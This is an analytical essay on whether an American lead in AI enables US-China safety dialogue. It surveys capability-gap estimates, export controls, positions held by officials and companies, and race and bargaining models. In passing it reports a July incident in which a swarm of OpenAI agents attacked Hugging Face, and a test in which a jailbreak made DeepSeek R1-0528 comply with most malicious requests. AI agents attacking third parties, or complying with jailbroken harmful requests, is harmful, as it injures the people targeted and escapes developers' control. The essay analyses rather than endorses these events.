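# Engaging Chinese AI researchers on safety and governance: when dialogue happens and what leverage does

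## Who talks to whom, and how far apart the two countries are in AI

The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier models, those at or near the highest AI capability of their time. The two governments agree on some of the dangers. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first international AI safety summit. It mentions catastrophic harm from misuse and from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The two countries are also rivals, and since 2020 the US government has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Export controls are rules that ban or require a license for the sale of goods, software or knowledge to foreign parties.

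People disagree about why Chinese participants discuss AI safety at all under these conditions. American officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, credit the American lead in AI. Others say that researchers on both sides should talk regardless of who is ahead, or that pressure drives the Chinese side away.

### The three tracks, and the people on the Chinese side

Diplomats sort talks by the standing of the people in the room:

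- Track 1 means official talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in 2024.
- Track 1.5 mixes officials, who attend in a private capacity, with outside experts. The cybersecurity dialogue that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and a state think tank in Beijing began in 2009 had this form.
- Track 2 consists of unofficial talks between private experts, often with the knowledge of their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists meet, are an example.

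Only Track 1 can commit a government, but the unofficial tracks are useful because participants can talk without having to make commitments. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology who joined several Track 2 meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that participants speak more candidly and need not reach a consensus that would become public. Governments also use these meetings to try out ideas. After China cut off military talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, American participants in Track 2 meetings floated proposals about the level and topics of renewed talks. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that her side afterwards took the ideas back into formal channels, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to resume the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired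 Air Force general, says the leaders' 2024 agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control was possible only because of years of quiet Track 2 work. Both accounts come from people who took part, and it is hard to know what the two governments would have done without the unofficial meetings.

The Chinese participants fall roughly into four groups. University scientists can discuss how models fail and how to test them. Company researchers at developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) know what their employers check before a release. Policy scholars at universities and think tanks study regulation and advise on it. Officials speak for ministries. The groups overlap a good deal. For example, the research institute Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 models as joint work with Tsinghua University, and the China AI Safety and Development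 Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of institutions rather than a single office.

Chinese companies and their government do not always make the same commitments. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges, but China's government did not join the intergovernmental statement, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. The same paper counts company documents as evidence about national policy, because large developers in both countries sit on standards bodies and take part in policy discussions. So a conversation with a company researcher may reach the state indirectly, though it cannot bind the state.

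### The gap in months

The usual measure of the capability gap between the two countries is the lag in months, or how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese model does today.

To answer, evaluators need a single scale for models that took different tests. Most of them borrow item response theory, a method from school examinations. In the version used by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

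pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fits these values to thousands of results, plots each model's capability against its release date, draws a trend line for each country and measures how far apart the lines are in time. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points on this scale triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's. The gap looks smaller when measured in time, because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

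Other evaluators use different tests, and some compare open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI tracks the best Chinese and American models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compares open-weight and closed models in a separate analysis. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), gives estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched that same month.

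| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five domains | April 2026 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
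| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch's index (own estimate) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro is about two months behind on DeepSeek's own benchmarks, but CAISI found a gap of eight months. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, and they tied on one of the mathematics contests. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, but cannot easily do so for a private one. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that public benchmarks understated the lag of open-weight models in general by almost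 a factor of two. It also cautions that people who run private tests often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

The same goes for the two figures for Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives agent tasks and short coding problems 58% of the weight in its index, so scaling01 reads the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems right, and a model could lag by six weeks on such an index but by much longer on hard mathematics or hacking.

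AISI has measured the gap in hacking directly. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks. On simulated network attacks, which require long chains of steps, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap had shrunk. But the institute warns against extending the result to other capabilities, or to the large jumps made in April by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

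The warning proved relevant later in July, when the British and American institutes jointly tested the stronger Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the newest CAISI evaluation of a Chinese model among those discussed here. On 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached between 28 and 29. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary and do not convert them into a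 lag in months. They switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

Rankings change faster than any of this. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). A claim that China has caught up or fallen back, if based on one month's ranking, probably reflects the timing of model releases.

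Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so the lag between released models understates the real one if American developers hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese developers do. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its announcement. scaling01's forecast also gives a longer lag, projecting from trend lines that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview some 9 to 11 months after its launch. This forecast deserves less weight than a measurement.

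I think China is generally roughly four to eight months behind in the second half of 2026, and further behind in advanced hacking.

The lower end comes from a blogger's estimate and the upper end from CAISI's test in the spring, so the range could be off by a couple of months in either direction.

### Open and closed, Chinese and American

People often use the gap between open-weight models and the frontier as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI notes that the two gaps look similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. But companies in either country can choose differently. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights on 4 November. Between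 those dates, the model counted towards China's frontier but not yet towards the open-weight frontier.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier, but China's lag would stay the same. Epoch puts the lag at seven months for Chinese models and four months for open-weight models. These figures don't show that open models are closer to the frontier than Chinese ones, because the first is an average over three years and the second covers a few months of 2026.

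The two lags also matter to different people. AISI treats the open-weight lag as the time defenders have before anyone, including criminals, can use today's hacking capabilities without safeguards. The China-to-US lag matters to the two governments because it affects what each can expect of the other.

### Models, chips, money and researchers

Chinese AI models trail American ones by a few months, but China is much further behind in data centres and private investment. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. The United States had 5,427 AI data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), citing the same index, reports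 that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude Chinese state spending.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute (the computing power used to train and run models) to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet GPT-5 scored only five points higher on the index, 150 against 145. Epoch marks its GPT-5 compute estimate as speculative.

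The gap between the two countries' models can stay small because knowledge spreads. The country that is behind can read papers, study open models and see which research directions worked. It can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Chips and data centres do not spread in this way. A country with more compute can also run more copies of a model and serve them faster, an advantage that tests of a single model don't measure.

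The American position is weaker when it comes to researchers. According to Caixin Global's account of the index, China's share of the 100 most cited AI papers rose from 33% in 2021 to 41% in 2024, and the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The size of the American lead therefore varies widely by field, and in some fields there is none.

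### A lead is not leverage

Leverage is the power to change another party's choice by offering or withholding something it wants. A country can be well ahead on some measure of AI and still have no leverage if the other side does not want what that country has, can get it elsewhere, or will be denied it under any circumstances. For example, if Washington would refuse to sell a chip to China whatever Beijing did, the refusal may slow Chinese developers down, but it gives Beijing no reason to change its policy on AI safety, because changing the policy would not get China the chip.

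A country can also have leverage without leading in AI. Taiwan has no model at the top of these rankings, yet its factories make the advanced chips that American data centres depend on. China is some months behind, but it has a say over whether its developers publish the weights of models that are good at hacking, which matters to other governments. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them or keep the safeguards in place. A Chinese promise to withhold them would therefore have value in Washington even if every Chinese model trailed every American one.

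Shanahan told KPBS that he now hears Chinese participants concede that they are not at parity in some areas and say that AI is too important not to discuss. The American lead and fear of the technology could explain this willingness to talk equally well, since both the lead and the danger were in plain view by 2026. Separating the two explanations requires cases where the gap changed and the danger did not, or the reverse. It is also unclear what pressure adds to either motive, and whether it produces concessions or only resentment. The answer may differ between a ministry, a company such as Moonshot and a professor at Tsinghua, so it matters whom foreigners can engage on the Chinese side and on whose behalf that person can speak.

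## The claim that an American lead makes dialogue possible

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in Beijing on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI. He wanted it to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he says the discussions are possible "because we are in the lead" and doubts the two sides would be having the same discussions "if they were this far ahead of us".

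Bessent did not say which government would have stayed away from talks without an American lead. Washington might refuse to talk if it were behind, for fear of looking weak or having to make concessions, or Beijing might see no point in talking if it were ahead. If he meant Washington, the lead explains only why the United States is willing to talk, and it might not give the United States any influence over what China agrees to.

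Chinese officials did not mention an American lead. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the dialogue five days later and, according to the news site Domino Theory, said it was meant to make AI serve human civilization and the common welfare. The omission is weak evidence that a lead didn't matter, since no government would announce that it was talking because it was behind.

It is also unclear how large a lead "this far" meant. CAISI's spring test had put the best DeepSeek model about eight months behind. On the day Bessent spoke, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, called for a much bigger lead.

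### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stops smuggling, prevents Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and curbs distillation of American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States does not close these loopholes, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China spreads cheap, adequate AI through its own economy and much of the world. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months", so the first future requires the lead to grow.

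Anthropic expects compute to widen the American lead. One analysis it cites projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Developers with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as models do more of the research.

Anthropic says it supports safety talks with "AI experts in China, when possible", and that the prospects for them are best when the United States has a large advantage in capability. In the first future it describes, the lead also gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic gives no example of a technological lead that produced such cooperation.

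Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. It also points to poor safety practice in China, where only 3 of 13 leading labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

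Anthropic says that it respects the work of Chinese scientists and that its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), not with them or the Chinese people. It also reports growing concern about AI safety among researchers in Chinese labs and policy circles. But it describes the labs as under the party's "jurisdiction and control", and the measures it recommends would affect the labs first. Engineers at a lab such as Moonshot who cannot get chips are among the experts Anthropic would like to talk to. By Anthropic's account, these researchers became more concerned while the American lead was small, which suggests that a long lead is not what makes Chinese scientists care about safety.

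### The claim taken apart

Bessent and Anthropic combine four claims that could each be true or false on their own: the leader can talk without endangering its lead, the follower wants something the leader has, the leader can set the terms, and both sides cut safety work when neither is far ahead.

Talks carry risks for the side that is ahead, because its delegates may reveal something useful or concede too much. A lead makes such losses easier to bear. Evidence that this governs American decisions would include records of officials approving or refusing talks because of their estimates of the gap, or a series of talks that lapsed as the gap closed. Bessent and Anthropic give neither. The United States was ahead when both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and when they met in Geneva, so neither event shows what it would do if it were behind. The country that is ahead may also feel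 less need to talk. In the first future Anthropic describes, the democracies write the rules of AI among themselves, and Chinese cooperation is welcome but hardly necessary.

It is easier to show that China wants American technology than that this demand gives Washington leverage. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips on China's AI "huge, really huge". Showing leverage would require an example of a safety measure that Beijing adopted in return for chips or model access, or withdrew when the chips did not come. Anthropic's recommendations would close every channel and offer nothing for good behaviour. According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests a trade that Anthropic leaves out, looser export controls in exchange for a safety pact. Washington also has something to ask for, because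 Bessent's protocol cannot keep open-weight Chinese models from criminals without Chinese help.

The best evidence on whether a larger American lead brings terms closer to what the United States wants would be the opening positions and final texts of negotiations held at different sizes of lead, but no such record exists for AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, expects that with a long lead the United States could choose its own rules and then push China to adopt them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assumes that Beijing will reject any limit on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes that Washington use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If Salib is right, a long lead can make agreement harder, because the agreement would lock in a worse position for China.

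Evidence for the parity argument would have to show that the same developers tested less when a rival was close than they did at other times. Anthropic's figures compare Chinese labs with American ones at a single point in time. The Chinese labs were also already months behind, so the figures can't show that catching up made them careless.

Blaming China for the pressure also overlooks competition among American labs. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An American lab's closest competitor is therefore usually another American lab. A two-year lead over China would remove one excuse for racing, but it would not reduce that competition.

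Competition can also spread good safety practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take an interest in it. Amodei runs the company that benefits, and this may not work between labs that recruit in different countries. Still, his account is some evidence against the idea that close rivals only push each other to cut corners.

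### Huang's case for talking whoever is ahead

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had taken a different view in April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether selling chips to China would help it build a similar model. Huang replied that treating China as an enemy was not the best way to make the world safe. He said it was essential for American and Chinese AI researchers to talk, and for the two sides to try to agree on what not to use AI for. He said such contact was "glaringly missing" because of American attitudes to China.

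Huang told Patel repeatedly that the United States should be first and should have more compute than anyone else, but he rejects the idea that denying chips to China is necessary for safety. He says China already has half of the world's AI researchers, enough compute to train a model like Mythos Preview, and enough spare electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

Patel answered that China might eventually train such a model, but American labs would get there first, giving American companies time to repair their software. He cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth of the computing power available to the United States. With less compute, China could also run fewer copies of the model, and a thousand automated hackers are less dangerous than a million. He argued that each additional chip helps China, but did not claim that China would be harmless below some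 threshold.

Huang replied that chip controls could produce the result Patel wanted only if China had no compute at all. This reply was weak, because controls that only delay China can still be useful. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws, and they have more time to do so the longer a rival takes to reach the same ability.

These points are compatible with dialogue, because a government can use its head start to repair software while its scientists discuss testing methods with Chinese colleagues. Patel's argument also gives no reason to wait for a lead of 12 to 24 months before starting talks. The weakness in Huang's proposal is that researchers can agree on what AI should not do but can't bind a ministry or an army.

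### Ding's critique of Anthropic

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven of Anthropic's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. Two of his objections are directly relevant to dialogue.

Ding notes that Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now says 2028. Ding's own research found that electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a year or two matters much less. During those years, chip controls would give China a reason to build its own supply, and once it had done so, it would no longer have a reason to bargain for American chips.

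A reader who admires Ding's book objected in a comment below the article that Ding barely considers AI that improves itself quickly. Ding does address it, with the example of a small OpenAI team that built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. Amodei has since reported that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, which strengthens the objection where it concerns developing new models. The objection applies less to Ding's point about adoption, because hospitals and armies can't reorganise as fast as a lab can train a model.

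The other objection is to Anthropic's assumption that a close race is more dangerous than a large American lead. Ding is not convinced, and he cites a formal model in which the effect of adding competitors depends on how capable they are. He also thinks that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments later hope to verify agreements with mechanisms built into the chips. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile and asks only that Anthropic admit this drawback.

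Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, also objects to the tone. According to Domino Theory, he thinks publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical dialogue harder.

Events in May fit both the claim that the American lead made talks possible and the claim that concessions did. Beijing confirmed official talks within days of Anthropic's publication, while strict controls on the best chips were in force. But Washington had also just relaxed some of those controls. On the day Bessent spoke, Reuters reported that the US government had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several large Chinese companies. Bessent told CNBC only that there had been "a lot of back-and-forth" on the matter.

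### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies would make money if Washington took their advice. The Star's *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* reports that Huang had spent a year pressing the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell more chips to China, and that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let it ship the H200. Huang complained to Patel that Nvidia used to have a large share of the Chinese market and no longer does. The most convenient approach to safety for Nvidia is dialogue without restrictions on chip sales.

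Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that sell cheaper models. In its preferred future, Chinese AI companies have no customers outside a small group of autocracies, so Anthropic would have fewer competitors in most of the world. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that by September Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

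The companies also depend on each other. Nvidia was investing $10 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to take up to a gigawatt of computing capacity from Nvidia. Amodei still called the H200 decision a "mistake", so Anthropic has been willing to oppose a supplier and investor on this question. Nvidia would also share in any profits Anthropic made from a longer American lead.

These interests are a reason to check the disputed facts, though they don't make either argument false. Huang's case that the controls are pointless depends on China having plenty of compute, while Anthropic's case that they work depends on compute there being scarce. Huang said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, whereas Anthropic's figure of 4% of Nvidia's output measures total processing power. Both could be correct, since many weaker chips can still add up to a small share. Huang also concedes that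 Chinese companies buy from Nvidia because its chips are better, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they can manage without them.

### How Beijing read an American proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the whole AI industry slow down. He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needs time to keep up. He also cites an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under his plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

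The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within two days. This was a good test of whether a lead makes dialogue easier, because the leading companies were offering to slow down and China, which was behind, stood to gain time.

Amodei attached conditions, however. He wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead, and he wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. By the newspaper's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs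 about chips and one sentence about sharing incident information with Beijing.

The Chinese state replied within two days. An editorial in the state-run Global Times on 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of "containment provisions targeting China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The editorial also accused the United States of seeking to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Asked about the essay the next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance" and called on all parties to work together.

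Simple arithmetic gives the suspicion some support. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind American ones and both countries halve their rate of progress. The gap in capability stays the same, but it now takes 16 months to cover, so the lag grows even though both countries slowed equally. If China also loses access to chips, it slows more than the United States and the lag grows further. If both countries stopped completely, China would remain behind for as long as the halt lasted.

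China would also have trouble verifying American promises. Amodei's evaluators would work inside American companies, and China would have to take their word. The New Indian Express adds that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. If the Chinese government suspects the United States of wanting to lock in its lead, a promise it can't check will not reassure it.

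Still, the episode is a poor test of how China would respond to a slowdown by itself. Amodei asked for the slowdown and the chip controls in the same essay, and both the Global Times and the ministry could have been reacting mainly to the controls. Guo criticised the hostility but did not reject slower development. The US government was not offering a slowdown either. The day Guo spoke, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, so Beijing would have been accepting terms that the American president had just refused. The responses also came from a ministry and a state newspaper, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers thought. A better test would be a US government proposal that included some relief from the chip controls, or at least a way for China to check American compliance.

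When The Korea Times reported the hostile words, Trump and Xi were still expected to discuss AI governance at a meeting planned for 24 September.

According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei said on 30 November that a complete pause was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He suggested instead that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" given how close the competition was.

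A lead also gives the leader time to be careful, whether or not it helps in bargaining. But if American labs delayed their work by ninety days to be careful while Chinese labs carried on, they would lose about half of a six-month lead, and Washington would have less of an advantage in negotiations. It could be cautious and keep its full lead only if China slowed down too, which would require the agreement that the lead was supposed to make possible.

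## What race and bargaining models predict about a capability gap

Bessent and Anthropic expect a large American lead to make AI development safer and talks more productive. Ding doubts that a close race is the more dangerous kind. Game theorists have studied both questions with formal models. They specify each side's choices and its payoff from every outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. Most of the models below are about how carefully rivals race, and only a few are about whether they can reach a deal.

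### How a lead affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

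A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader always wins. Its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

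To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ / e. If the leader's safety were higher than that, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

Suppose enmity is 0.8. A leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.125, so the chance of disaster is 87.5%. With a lead of 0.6, it chooses 0.75, and the chance falls to 25%. Once the lead reaches 0.8, the leader chooses full safety. Nobody has worked out how many months these leads represent.

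The formula supports Anthropic's claim about near parity, but enmity matters as much as the lead. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity also doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. In this model, chip controls that increased the American lead would therefore not improve the leader's safety if they increased enmity in the same proportion.

Δ is also the leader's distance from the second team, whichever country that team is in. If the second team is another American lab, a longer lead over China does not change Δ. The model can't settle whether that longer lead matters, though, because it assumes equal enmity between every pair of teams, and American labs may fear a Chinese victory more than a victory by another American lab.

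Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The teams in their model can't do any of this, because each one only chooses a safety level and then the race ends. They can't make offers or promises, and there is no second round in which to punish a team that cheats.

### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. The risk is highest when capabilities are public because two teams that can see they are close have a strong reason to cut corners.

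With less enmity, the risk can instead be higher when capabilities are private. At an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. A team that knows only that it is weak takes risks in the hope that its rival is weak too, whereas a team that can see its rival's capability may learn that the rival is too far ahead to catch.

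Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model two states race, and state i wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level. The number m measures how decisive the race is, or how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10.

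More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners a little gives a much better chance of winning. When capabilities are made public, states compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

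AI's place on this scale is uncertain. If models that improve themselves can turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, m is high, and publishing precise comparisons of American and Chinese models could make the race worse. If AI takes many years to change economies and armies, as Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests, m is low and publishing them should ease the race. Both governments can read test results for released models, but neither fully knows what the other side's labs have not released.

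The paper illustrates its results with historical cases. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite project, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. This shows that public news of a close race can speed it up. The case is weaker evidence about disasters, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

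In an extension of the original model, the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care. AI looks more like this version than the original, because people could lose control of a system in the country that is behind as well as in the one that is ahead.

### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a capability gap can be more dangerous than a tie. In its model, two states progress through three levels of knowledge about a technology, which is safe at the third level. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

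A follower at the first level has no weaker version to deploy, so it must either take the full risk or wait. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of disaster is 11% if a state deploys at the limit of its knowledge and 1% if it deploys one step below that limit. A follower that reaches the second level can therefore deploy the first-level capability at a 1% risk instead of 11%.

The follower gambles only if enmity makes it badly want to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a decent chance of winning. If either condition fails, it waits, and the gap is safer than a tie. A country four to eight months behind probably meets the second condition, so whether it gambles depends largely on enmity. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing general advice from this result, but suggest that reducing enmity may be better than trying to widen or narrow the gap.

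*Safety Not Guaranteed* differs from Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* because the follower may deploy first and cause the disaster itself. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a follower whose rivals can see its capability never wins, so it is dangerous only because it puts pressure on the leader.

The same model shows how safety research can backfire. With enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states can hold back from deploying as long as the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. A discovery that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. This is less of a problem between bitter rivals, because they are more likely to deploy the dangerous version anyway, so any improvement in its safety helps. This is an argument for sharing safety research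 with an adversary, though many people would be most reluctant to share it then.

### Bargaining when the gap is moving

In bargaining models, rivals can settle instead of racing, and how they expect the gap to change can matter more than its present size. Political scientists call this the problem of shifting power and associate it with James Fearon and Robert Powell. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Fearon's 1995 work to show that, as a result, a state may attack a rival to stop it from developing a technology that would change the balance of power.

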